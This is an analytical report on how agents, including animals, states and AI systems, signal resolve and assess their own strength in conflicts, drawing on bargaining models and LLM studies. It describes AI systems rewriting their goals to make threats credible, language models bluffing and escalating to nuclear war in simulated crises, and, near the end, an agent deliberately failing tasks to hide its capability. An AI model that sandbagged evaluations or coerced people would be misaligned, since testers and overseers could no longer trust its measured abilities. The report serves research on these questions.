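It is also unclear how much animals use the information their rivals provide. Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood published a review in 2008 of research on how animals judge the value of a prize, and another in 2009 of research on fighting ability. They later summarized the field in Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* For years, biologists had found that contests were shorter when the rivals differed more in size, and concluded that animals compare themselves with their opponents. Elwood and Phil Taylor then simulated animals that knew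 nothing about their opponents and gave up at a limit set by their own size. The same pattern appeared, because when the difference in size is large, the loser is usually small and gives up early.

A better test measures the effect of each animal's size separately. In contests between male amphipods (small shrimplike animals), heavier losers held out longer, but the winner's weight made no difference. Researchers who reanalyzed older data on stalk-eyed flies this way found that losers responded only to their own size. Most species studied recently show this self-assessment. Pigs are among the exceptions, since they compare themselves with rivals, though they need experience of contests to do it well.

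How hard an animal fights can depend on how much it has at stake. Hermit crabs fight over the shells they live in, and an attacker with a poor shell is more likely to escalate against a defender with a good one. Defenders with poor shells resist less. This doesn't show that a crab can tell how much its opponent values the prize, although the condition of the opponent's shell would be a useful clue.

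*Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025) analysed 80 effect sizes from 36 species and found that species with high-cost contests consistently relied on self-assessment, while species with low-cost contests showed no consistent pattern. This was the reverse of the idea being tested, that animals assess their rivals most carefully when fights are dangerous. Massote and colleagues suggest that in species with high-cost contests, losing or fleeing damages an animal's chances of reproducing so badly that it has to fight no matter who the opponent is.

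Fatal fights between honeybee queens fit this explanation. At most one of several newly emerged queens can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death. A loser has no future reproduction to protect, so even a weak queen gains nothing by withdrawing. In such cases an opponent could infer an animal's resolve from its situation, without any signal. The comparison with AI agents is loose, since natural selection shaped this behavior over many generations. But an AI agent that can see what its opponent would lose by giving way may learn more about the opponent's resolve from that than from anything the opponent says.

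### Can an AI system's goals be read?

On one view, AI systems will find it as hard to prove resolve as states do. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, and none of those numbers is a measure of what the model would sacrifice for a given end. An opponent with a complete copy could still do little more than run it and watch. The copy's behavior would be informative only if it believed its losses were real. A copy that suspected a test might behave differently, and one that wanted to look tough could hold out without losing anything.

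Costly signals run into a related difficulty. The payment of 0.4 convinced A only because A knew what that sum was worth to each type of B. People can usually assume that a government minds losing money or soldiers. With an AI system whose goals nobody knows, a sacrifice that looks large may cost the system nothing it cares about. (The system might also misjudge its own values, in which case even an honest report would mislead.)

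The opposing view is that software could make resolve easier to prove, because an agent might show its opponent the code that determines its goals, or even rewrite those goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea of rewriting goals. A utility function specifies everything an agent cares about, and an agent normally has good reason to keep its own unchanged. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it will usually keep the old one.

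Other agents can change this calculation. Suppose an AI threatens to punish Alice if she treats it badly. She knows that punishing her afterward would only waste the AI's resources, so she ignores the threat. If the AI visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break its word, Alice believes the threat and treats it well. The AI is then better off, even judged by its old goals. Miller and colleagues borrow the basic idea from Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI might deter attackers by making itself want revenge.

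In the earlier example, an unresolved B could add to its goals a dislike of giving way after a threat, equivalent to a loss of 0.1. This would have the same effect as the deposit, without needing the third party. It would also carry the same risk that two agents that had both made themselves unwilling to give way would fight over a dispute they could once have settled.

Miller and colleagues name three conditions under which an AI is likely to want such a change. It must expect the change to advance its old goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An AI far more powerful than all other agents would not care how they treat it, so it would have no reason to change.

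The sceptical view denies the third condition, so the two sides disagree mainly about how AI systems will be built. The sceptics have the better case about current language models, which contain no separate utility function that an opponent could read or the model could edit. Miller and colleagues have a better case about systems designed around explicit goals, though they acknowledge difficulties there too. In the story that opens their paper, an AI rewrites its code to make its goals easier for people to understand, because it realizes its programmers will suspect it of pretending. It later worries that its past self may have hidden a switch that would restore its original goals. An agent that can change its goals once may be able to do it again, and Miller and colleagues note that this ability would make others less willing to rely on its concern for its reputation.

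An agent can avoid some of these problems by having an ordinary program enforce its commitment. The program could hold B's deposit and release it under agreed conditions, and A could check the program without understanding B's goals. If B bargains for a company, the company loses the deposit when B gives way, so A needs to know only that the company cares about losing the money. A still doesn't learn how resolved B was to begin with, but the deposit gives the company a reason to have B stand firm.

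### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models convey and judge resolve. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each side first assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. It then announced an intended action and chose a real one, without seeing the opponent's choice. The options ran from surrender through conventional operations to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne scored each one on a scale that reached 1,000. Payne could therefore measure bluffing by comparing what a model announced with what it did.

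The models' announcements matched their actions about 70 per cent of the time. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70 per cent of its actions in the middle of the scale and 60 per cent at the top were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

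Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. This limits what we can learn about signaling from the games, because a signal of resolve is useful mainly when the opponent is prepared to concede something.

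Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up escalation instead of deterring it. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, nuclear weapons came into play on turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. But the evidence for a general rule is weak. GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as highly credible, and that game ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. The two copies of Gemini, which didn't trust each other, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Each pairing played only one game, so the differences may come from the models themselves and not from how credible they found each other.

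The results reversed when the games had a deadline.

| Share of games won against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% (6 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% (0 of 4) | 75% (6 of 8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% (1 of 4) | 38% (3 of 8) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and then did. Opponents rated its resolve as highly credible more often than any other model's, but they believed it would hold back, so they escalated against it. It lost all of these games despite having more nuclear strength than its opponents, 57 per cent to 43. With a deadline, its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale. Because the material balance was the same, Payne attributes the change in its results to its willingness to use its weapons.

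Opponents that had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 misjudged what it would do. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing its opponent's habit of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war.

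In the bargaining model, a deadline makes defeat final, which raises the value of acting now and lowers c/v. An opponent that estimates resolve from past behavior will misjudge it if the stakes have since changed. The honeybee queens' situation, in which the loser gets no second chance, would have been a better guide to GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline than its record.

Only some of Payne's scenarios had deadlines, so the design can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of other scenario features. Each win rate is also based on eight games or fewer. The models had nothing real to lose, and their instructions assigned particular temperaments to the leaders they played. The games are therefore better evidence of how models judge one another's resolve than of how much loss any of them would accept. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 its usual restraint,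 but can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Because GPT-5.2 lost that restraint under time pressure, Payne recommends that safety evaluators test models under different time limits, as well as in different scenarios and against different opponents.

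## What happens when an agent does not know its own strength?

This report has so far assumed that an agent with hidden strength knows how strong it is. A new AI system may not know, because nobody has yet seen it in the kind of contest it is about to enter, and its opponent may know no more than it does. Their shared ignorance doesn't cause conflict by itself, but it gives each agent a reason to find out its own strength in secret. If one does, a dispute that was sure to be settled may end in a fight.

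### When neither side knows

In the first section, two agents who thought A's chance of winning was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7 bargained as if it were 0.6. If they thought it could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1, with the same average, the bargaining range would still run from 0.5 to 0.7. A contest that an agent can only win or lose is worth the same to it whether its chance of winning is exactly 0.6 or only averages 0.6.

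Risk aversion makes a settlement more attractive because it replaces the gamble of conflict with a certain share. Fearon points out that two risk-averse leaders would both prefer some settlements to war even if war cost them nothing. In his example, two players have $100 to divide. If they could fight for the whole sum for free, with even chances, and each valued money by its square root, $100 would be worth only twice as much as $25. An even chance at $100 would then be worth the same as $25 for certain, so both players would choose any split that gave them more than $25 each over fighting.

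Some agents may also dislike not knowing the odds, and plan for the worst ones they consider possible. In the example with 0.5 and 0.7, A would count on winning half the time and B only 30 per cent of the time. With costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range would widen to 0.4–0.8.

New evidence doesn't upset the peace if both sides see it. A public test that put A's chance at 0.7 would move the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agents would settle on terms that suited A better. (All this assumes a common prior, since agents with different priors can disagree about the odds without any private information.)

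### Testing in secret

States put effort into assessing themselves. Russia used its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. American administrations privately gauged the domestic political costs of war before the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gibilisco and colleagues, who give these examples, ask what happens when an agent can learn its strength without its opponent knowing.

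In their model, A makes B a single offer, which B accepts or fights. At first neither knows B's strength s, which is equally likely to take any value from −δ/2 to δ/2, so a larger δ means more uncertainty. Before A makes its offer, B can pay k to learn s exactly. A sees neither the result nor whether B ran the test. If they fight:

- B wins with probability p̄ + λs, where p̄ is its average chance;
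- B's cost is cB − (1 − λ)s;
- conflict is worth p̄ − cB + s to B and 1 − p̄ − λs − cA to A.

As in the first section, the uncertainty is purely about capability when λ is 1 and purely about B's own costs when λ is 0.

If p̄ is 0.5, each side's cost is 3/16 (0.1875), δ is 0.5 and λ is 1, B's chance of winning lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Conflict is then worth between 0.0625 and 0.5625 to B, and 0.3125 on average.

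If B can't test its own strength, A offers 0.3125, the least B will accept, and B accepts. A test is most valuable to B at this offer, because B is indifferent between accepting and fighting. Half the time, the test would show that fighting was worth more than the offer, by 0.125 on average, so knowing the result is worth 0.0625 to B. If A offered 0.4375, only a quarter of the possible results would lead B to fight instead, B would gain 0.0625 on average in those cases, and the test would be worth about 0.016. The test would also be worth less if the offer were very low, because B would refuse it anyway and could gain only by learning that it was weak enough to accept.

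If A is sure that B has tested itself, A offers 0.4375. If A offered slightly more, a few more types of B would accept, and each would save A 0.375, the two sides' total loss from fighting. But A would also have to give the increase to every type that would have accepted the lower offer. The gain and the loss balance when three quarters of the types accept, so conflict occurs a quarter of the time.

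If the test costs more than 0.0625, B never tests itself and there is no conflict. If it costs less than about 0.016, B always tests itself. Between those figures, A can't be certain whether B has tested itself. Suppose the test costs 0.04. If A thought B hadn't tested itself, A would offer 0.3125, and the test would be worth more than it cost. If A thought B had tested itself, A would offer 0.4375, and the test would be worth less than it cost. In equilibrium, B tests itself 87 per cent of the time and A offers 0.3625, which makes the test worth exactly 0.04.

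| Cost of the test | A's offer | Chance that B tests itself | Chance that a tested B fights | Overall chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4375 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.0225 | 0.4125 | 95% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.04 | 0.3625 | 87% | 40% | 35% |
| Just under 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Above 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0% | – | 0% |

Conflict is most likely when the test is only just worth running, even though B then tests itself less often than it would if the test took fewer resources. A test that takes more resources is worthwhile only if the offer is lower, and more types of B refuse a lower offer. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that when uncertainty is small relative to the losses from conflict, as it is here, lower offers always raise the chance of conflict by more than less frequent testing reduces it.

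B gains little from being able to test itself. When a test costs just under 0.0625, B's average payoff, net of testing costs, is 0.3125, the same as if it could not test itself. A's average payoff falls from 0.6875 to about 0.49. Fighting and testing use up about a fifth of the prize.

An arbitrator could remove B's motive for testing its strength by fixing B's share at 0.6, because no test result could then make B prefer conflict. A would also prefer those terms to fighting an average B. But A does better by making its own offer, even with the risk of conflict, so it would not agree to arbitration if it could choose.

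### When fighting costs little

In that example, A offers more to a B that has tested itself, but A offers such a B less if δ is more than twice the total cost of conflict. Suppose fighting costs each side only 0.05. An uninformed B will accept 0.45. Satisfying the stronger types of an informed B would take a large offer, and fighting isn't bad enough to justify that, so A would offer an informed B only 0.30, which four in five informed Bs would refuse.

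If running the test lowers B's payoff by between 0.01 and 0.0625, A chooses randomly between the two offers. At 0.04, A offers 0.45 about 57 per cent of the time, B tests itself 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of conflict is 59 per cent. In about 8 per cent of disputes, A offers 0.30 to a B that hasn't tested itself. B expects 0.45 from fighting, so it refuses. If A had known that B was uninformed, it would have offered 0.45 and they would have settled. Gibilisco and colleagues call this triggering war "accidentally". B would like to prove that it hasn't run a test, but it can't, just as Dye's silent manager can't prove that there is no news.

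Learning can prevent conflict here because B always refuses 0.30 when it does not know its own strength, but accepts it if a test shows that it is weak. Once the cost of the test falls below 0.01, B tests itself every time, and the chance of conflict drops from 84 to 80 per cent.

### Unknown strength and unknown costs

An agent may also be unsure how much a conflict would cost it. In the first example, with costs of 3/16, changing λ from 1 to 0 makes B more willing to test itself. B now always does so when the test costs less than 0.035, up from 0.016, and conflict then follows 37.5 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent.

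Conflict is less likely in the capability version because A makes a better offer. To win over one more type of B, A has to satisfy a B that is stronger than average. If that strength is capability, fighting this B would also go worse than average for A, so A offers more to avoid it. When conflict costs are low, however, the last type that A wins over is weaker than average. If the difference is in capability, A would do better than average by fighting this type, so it has less reason to avoid conflict. With conflict costs of 0.05 and very low testing costs, conflict follows 80 per cent of the time if the unknown is all capability, and 73 per cent if three tenths of it concerns B's own costs.

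Gibilisco and colleagues also find that more uncertainty can make conflict less likely, but only if the uncertainty is already large and sufficiently about B's own costs, and the test has a moderate cost. In one of their examples, both sides know that B's chance of winning is 0.6. B's cost averages 0.1, A's is 0.05 and the test's is 0.05. As δ rises past 0.9, B goes from testing itself 86 per cent of the time to always testing itself, and the chance of conflict falls from about 71 per cent to 67 per cent. If the uncertainty is purely about capability, more of it never makes conflict less likely.

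This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because it requires some types of B to gain more from fighting than A loses. When δ is 0.9, B's cost of fighting lies between −0.35 and 0.55, so some types would gain from the fighting itself. The strongest type would gain 0.35 while A lost only 0.05, and no division of the prize could satisfy both. When uncertainty is already high, increasing it makes B more willing to test itself only if δ exceeds 2(cA + cB)/(1 − λ), which is the same threshold above which such types exist. A spiteful agent might be one of them. If two agents always have some settlement they both prefer to conflict, more uncertainty can't bring peace in this way.

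Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that Tchaouchev's study of medieval sieges could support the capability half of their theory, since commanders fought less once they agreed on what cannons could do. But the news from Constantinople was public, so the study doesn't test their claims about secret learning. They also warn that a correlation between uncertainty and war is weak evidence for or against bargaining models, because states choose how much to find out.

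### Not knowing what the other side knows

Two agents can fight even when both know exactly how strong each of them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late, they have mutual knowledge, but each may think that nobody else has heard. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

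Suppose B's chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability, and B knows which. Fighting costs each side 0.1, and this time B makes the single demand. There is a 20 per cent chance that A has secretly discovered B's strength. An uninformed A expects to win 40 per cent of the time, so it will concede up to 0.7, and both types of B demand that much. A weak B could have had 0.6 for certain, but demanding 0.7 brings it

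0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

on average. If A has in fact discovered that B is weak, it refuses and they fight. Both knew the true odds, and if B had known that A knew, it would have asked for 0.6 and A would have accepted.

Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* examines how a lack of common knowledge can make war rational. Further bargaining does not always clear up the misunderstanding. Chadefaux shows that there is still no peaceful equilibrium when the basic game is extended to two periods, with infinitely many types of player B.

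In the secret-testing model, B could remove A's doubt by proving that it had run a test, without revealing the result. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that states might do this by publicizing a military exercise and censoring what they learned from it. In the first example, with a test that costs 0.04, A would then raise its offer from 0.3625 to 0.4375, and the chance of conflict would fall from 35 to 25 per cent.

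But this kind of publicity also leads B to run tests that it would otherwise skip. If the test costs 0.1, B won't run it in secret, and the agents settle. If B can show that it ran the test, A's offer goes up by 0.125, so B runs it, and a quarter of these disputes end in conflict.

### Animals that learn by fighting

An animal has no private test of this kind and learns its strength largely by fighting. Fawcett and Johnstone (2010), in *Learning your own strength*, model animals that are either strong or weak but don't know which. When two meet, each chooses to be aggressive ("Hawk") or to hold back ("Dove"). A Hawk takes the prize from a Dove, and two Doves are equally likely to get it. Two Hawks fight, and the loser is harmed.

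Fawcett and Johnstone, in *Finding the ESS*, the mathematical appendix, work out what an animal should infer from its record. Let p1 be the share of strong animals in the population and p0 the share of weak ones. If a strong animal wins a fight with probability x1 and a weak one with probability x0, then an animal that has won n of its f fights is strong with probability

p1·x1ⁿ(1 − x1)ᶠ⁻ⁿ / [p1·x1ⁿ(1 − x1)ᶠ⁻ⁿ + p0·x0ⁿ(1 − x0)ᶠ⁻ⁿ].

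If half of all animals are strong, and strong animals win 70 per cent of their fights while weak ones win 30 per cent, an animal that has never fought has a 50 per cent chance of being strong. One defeat lowers that chance to 30 per cent, and a second lowers it to 16 per cent. Its chance of winning the next fight falls from 50 per cent to 42 per cent after the first defeat and to 36 per cent after the second.

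An early fight is worth more to an animal than the prize alone, because what the animal learns will guide its later encounters. Fawcett and Johnstone therefore expect young, inexperienced animals to be more aggressive. In their model, an animal remembers only a limited number of fights, and once its memory is full, it learns nothing from another fight.

Shared ignorance is harmless in a single dispute, but an agent that expects many disputes may fight an early one to find out how strong it is, even though neither side has any private information. It may also stop learning too soon. In the example, 9 per cent of strong animals lose their first two fights. If one of them then plays Dove, it gains no new evidence and may never discover that it was just unlucky.

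The evidence from real animals is mixed. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* (2020) compared young pigs in their first and second contests. When the second opponent had won its first contest, pigs that had lost theirs were more likely than pigs that had won to fight less fiercely than before. This fits the idea that young animals begin aggressively and back off as they learn their limits. But *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* (2013) found that the result of a male's first contest had no significant effect on the result of his second. Only relative size affected who won the first contest; age and social experience did not.

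### Cheap tests for AI agents

Unlike an animal, a software agent may be able to rehearse a contest many times before risking anything. How this would affect conflict is an inference from the secret-testing model, and it depends on how the resources needed for rehearsal compare with the stakes.

Suppose a set of simulated contests costs an agent $10,000 in computing time, and that fighting costs each side 3/16 of whatever is in dispute, as in the first example. If the stakes are below $160,000, the agent doesn't test itself and the dispute ends peacefully. Just above that figure, the chance of conflict rises to 40 per cent. It then falls as the stakes grow, to 25 per cent for stakes of $640,000 or more, where the agent always tests itself.

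Halving the price of the test raises the chance of conflict from zero to 37 per cent in a dispute over $100,000, but lowers it from 32 to 25 per cent in a dispute over $320,000. Cheaper self-testing would therefore make conflict more likely in small disputes and less likely in some larger ones. In those larger disputes, conflict would still be more likely than if nobody could test at all.

The timing of B's decision to test itself could matter as much as how much the test lowers its payoff. Gibilisco and colleagues assume that A can't see whether B has tested itself and that B must decide before it sees the offer, which they consider realistic for a fast-moving crisis between states. They also describe the alternative, in which B sees the offer first and A can keep B from testing by offering terms good enough to accept without a test. In the first example, where the test lowers B's payoff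 by 0.04, an offer of 0.3625 is enough, and A keeps 0.6375 instead of averaging 0.47.

An AI agent B that can test its own strength in seconds could easily wait for its opponent A to make an offer before testing. A should then give B enough time to test before replying, since B may otherwise test in advance. Peace is still not certain, because B neither gains nor loses by testing early, and A can't rule out that B has done so.

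If conflict costs little and testing costs very little, A won't offer B enough to keep it from testing its own strength. When conflict costs each side 0.05, A prefers to let B test itself if the test costs less than about 0.025. If the test costs less than 0.01, A offers 0.30 and four in five disputes end in conflict. Above 0.01, A has to offer more to make the test worth running. More types of B then accept, but the chance of conflict is still almost 70 per cent when the test costs 0.025. Conflict between software agents might well cost as little as this example assumes, if each could restore what it lost from a backup.

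Two agents built on the same model might have less private information about their strength. Each could run the contest between copies of itself and learn much of what its opponent would learn from a private test. But these tests wouldn't reveal how the agents differ in computing power, tools and instructions.

The model also lets only B test itself, though among AI agents A probably could too. A's offer would then reveal part of what A had learned, a complication that Gibilisco and colleagues leave to future research. They also assume that the test shows B's strength exactly, but a real agent would have to guess how its opponent would fight, and an AI system may overrate its own performance even after practice.

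## How well do AI systems predict their own performance?

Language models overestimated their own performance in nearly every study that asked them to predict it. Most can still predict, somewhat better than chance, which tasks they are likely to fail. Bargaining models usually assume that an agent either knows its own strength or knows no more about it than its opponent does. Language models seem to fall between these two cases, with limited knowledge of their own ability and a tendency to overestimate it.

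### Overconfidence and discrimination

Suppose an agent can do five of ten tasks but gives itself an 80 per cent chance of success on each. Its overconfidence is 30 percentage points, the gap between its average forecast and its actual success rate of 50 per cent. A second agent can also do five of the tasks, and gives itself a 95 per cent chance on each of those and 85 per cent on each of the others. It is more overconfident, by 40 points, but it gives every task it can do a higher forecast than every task it can't.

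Researchers call this ability to separate the groups discrimination, and usually measure it with AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1, which is perfect separation. Anyone who knows the second agent's bias can correct for it, but no correction will make the first agent's forecasts distinguish successes from failures.

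### Forecasts before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making the forecasts. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that could reason first might solve the task before making its forecast.

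Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting their performance than less capable ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish the two kinds of task tended to improve. Most Claude models were still worse at making this distinction than several of the Llama and GPT models.

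### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In the second experiment, which penalized overconfidence, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier contracts and their outcomes.

The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none of them had solved. The 512 trials covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts at each position were solvable. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that declined everything. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

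Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and earned much more by the end. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, the same rate as a perfect forecaster. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models generally learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

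The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more selective about which contracts they accepted. Sonnet 3.5 got no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, but a model that can do this even slightly will profit from declining the contracts it is least confident it can solve. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and after repeated failures, all of them still predicted success more than half the time on average.

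Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices were rational given what they believed. They found that each model mostly followed a cut-off, accepting contracts when its forecast was above a certain level and declining them when it was below. At the cut-off p, a model with profit w should be indifferent between the gamble and staying put:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

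where u is the value it places on each level of profit. For example, a model that minds losing a dollar twice as much as it likes gaining one should have a cut-off of two thirds. The researchers used the cut-offs to work out u for each model. All the models valued more money over less and were averse to risk, which is why a small drop in their forecasts led them to decline many more contracts.

The models therefore chose sensibly, given their inflated forecasts. A model that gives itself an 80 per cent chance expects to make 60 cents on a contract, but if its true chance is 50 per cent, it will make nothing on average. The test of rationality was fairly lenient, since the researchers picked whichever cut-off best fitted each model's choices at each level of profit. The result still supports applying rational bargaining models to such agents, as long as the bargaining models use the agents'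 beliefs about their strength instead of their actual strength.

### Forecasts during and after a task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents forecast their own success better once they have started work. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software problems. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each take up to 70 actions per task, and they re-estimated their chance of success after every action.

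All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Just four of the ten models discriminated significantly better between success and failure after submitting their work than after their first action: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence also rose on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

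In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent running on the same model made the forecasts. Before the work began, this agent could read the software but not run or change it. It also judged the work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and again when it was finished.

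| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

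After an ordinary review, Gemini's forecast was the furthest off, at 77 per cent when the actual success rate was 22 per cent. Opus briefly underestimated its success rate three quarters of the way through. The drop in confidence was little help in predicting which attempts would fail, because confidence fell by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones.

Seeing the finished work didn't help the forecasters discriminate between successes and failures. Opus's score fell from 0.64 before the attempt to 0.55 after an ordinary review, GPT's from 0.62 to 0.58, and Gemini's from 0.53 to 0.51. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, a forecaster identified the main risk in advance and gave the attempt a 45 per cent chance of success. After the attempt,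 the reviewer saw tidy code and raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed.

Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs, which Kaddour and colleagues call adversarial prompting, lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT's forecasts fell by almost the same amount on good and bad work, so the prompt corrected some of its bias without helping it tell good work from bad. Gemini and Opus lowered their forecasts more on work that failed, which suggests they found real faults, though these differences too could be due to chance. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. After the bug hunt, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks and were right on 38 per cent of those.

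### Models released in 2026

The pattern mostly holds for the newest models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on long engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft. The models could practice on some cases, but their scores depended on hidden ones. After each attempt, the model read the log of its own work and predicted its score. All fourteen overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average, with overestimates ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true score, but only 55 per cent of the ranges contained it.

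The models' main error was expecting their practice results to carry over to the hidden cases. They scored 18 points higher on the practice cases than on the hidden ones but expected a difference of only 5.5. On two tasks that required solutions to work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions, they forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. In about half the attempts, the models mentioned a risk that their work would not generalize, but their forecasts for those attempts were just as inflated. They were better at ranking their attempts than at predicting their scores. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight captured 41 per cent of the gain from choosing the best one with hindsight.

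Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success before they started tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 to 15 points too high, while those of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model were 38 to 41 points too high. All the models gave lower forecasts on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their success rates fell by more. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77 per cent confident on average but succeeded only 31 per cent of the time.

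*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models to score their own attempts to rebuild computer programs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, but its accuracy on these tasks was 96.8 per cent, so it had little room to overestimate. On one program, both newer models guessed around 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

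Newer models aren't always better at judging themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models at the time, had the worst-calibrated confidence in its answers of all the models tested. Within each generation, the larger model was better calibrated.

People are often overconfident too, and the few available comparisons don't show that they forecast their own performance better than models do. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for their programming tasks, which would have been expensive to collect. They cite research by Trent Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models usually distinguished their successes from their failures at least as well as people did. The models' scores on this measure were similar to those on the programming tasks. In other research they cite, models adjusted their confidence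 to a task's difficulty less than people did.

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that AI agents mostly overestimate how long theirs will take. In one early test, GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and finished in 17.5.

### From tasks to opponents

All these studies measure skill against a fixed standard, such as a set of software tests. An opponent in a conflict can adapt, look for weaknesses and improve. An agent could know exactly which attacks it can carry out and still not know its chance of winning against a defender it has never met. (Whether models can forecast beating an opponent is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

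Cole and colleagues' result on hidden cases may be the one that most resembles a conflict, because an opponent can choose conditions that an agent has not practiced for. If agents rehearse conflicts the way these models practiced engineering, a secret test may give them an inflated estimate of their capability rather than the exact result that Gibilisco and colleagues assumed.

Overconfidence could also make it harder for an agent to hide its strength. Suppose an agent wants to score 60 on a test of 100 tasks and believes it can do them all. It deliberately fails 40 and tries its best on the other 60. If it can do only 70 per cent of the tasks and can't tell which, it will score about 42. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough that testers would probably notice.

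### Is an agent's knowledge of its capability private?

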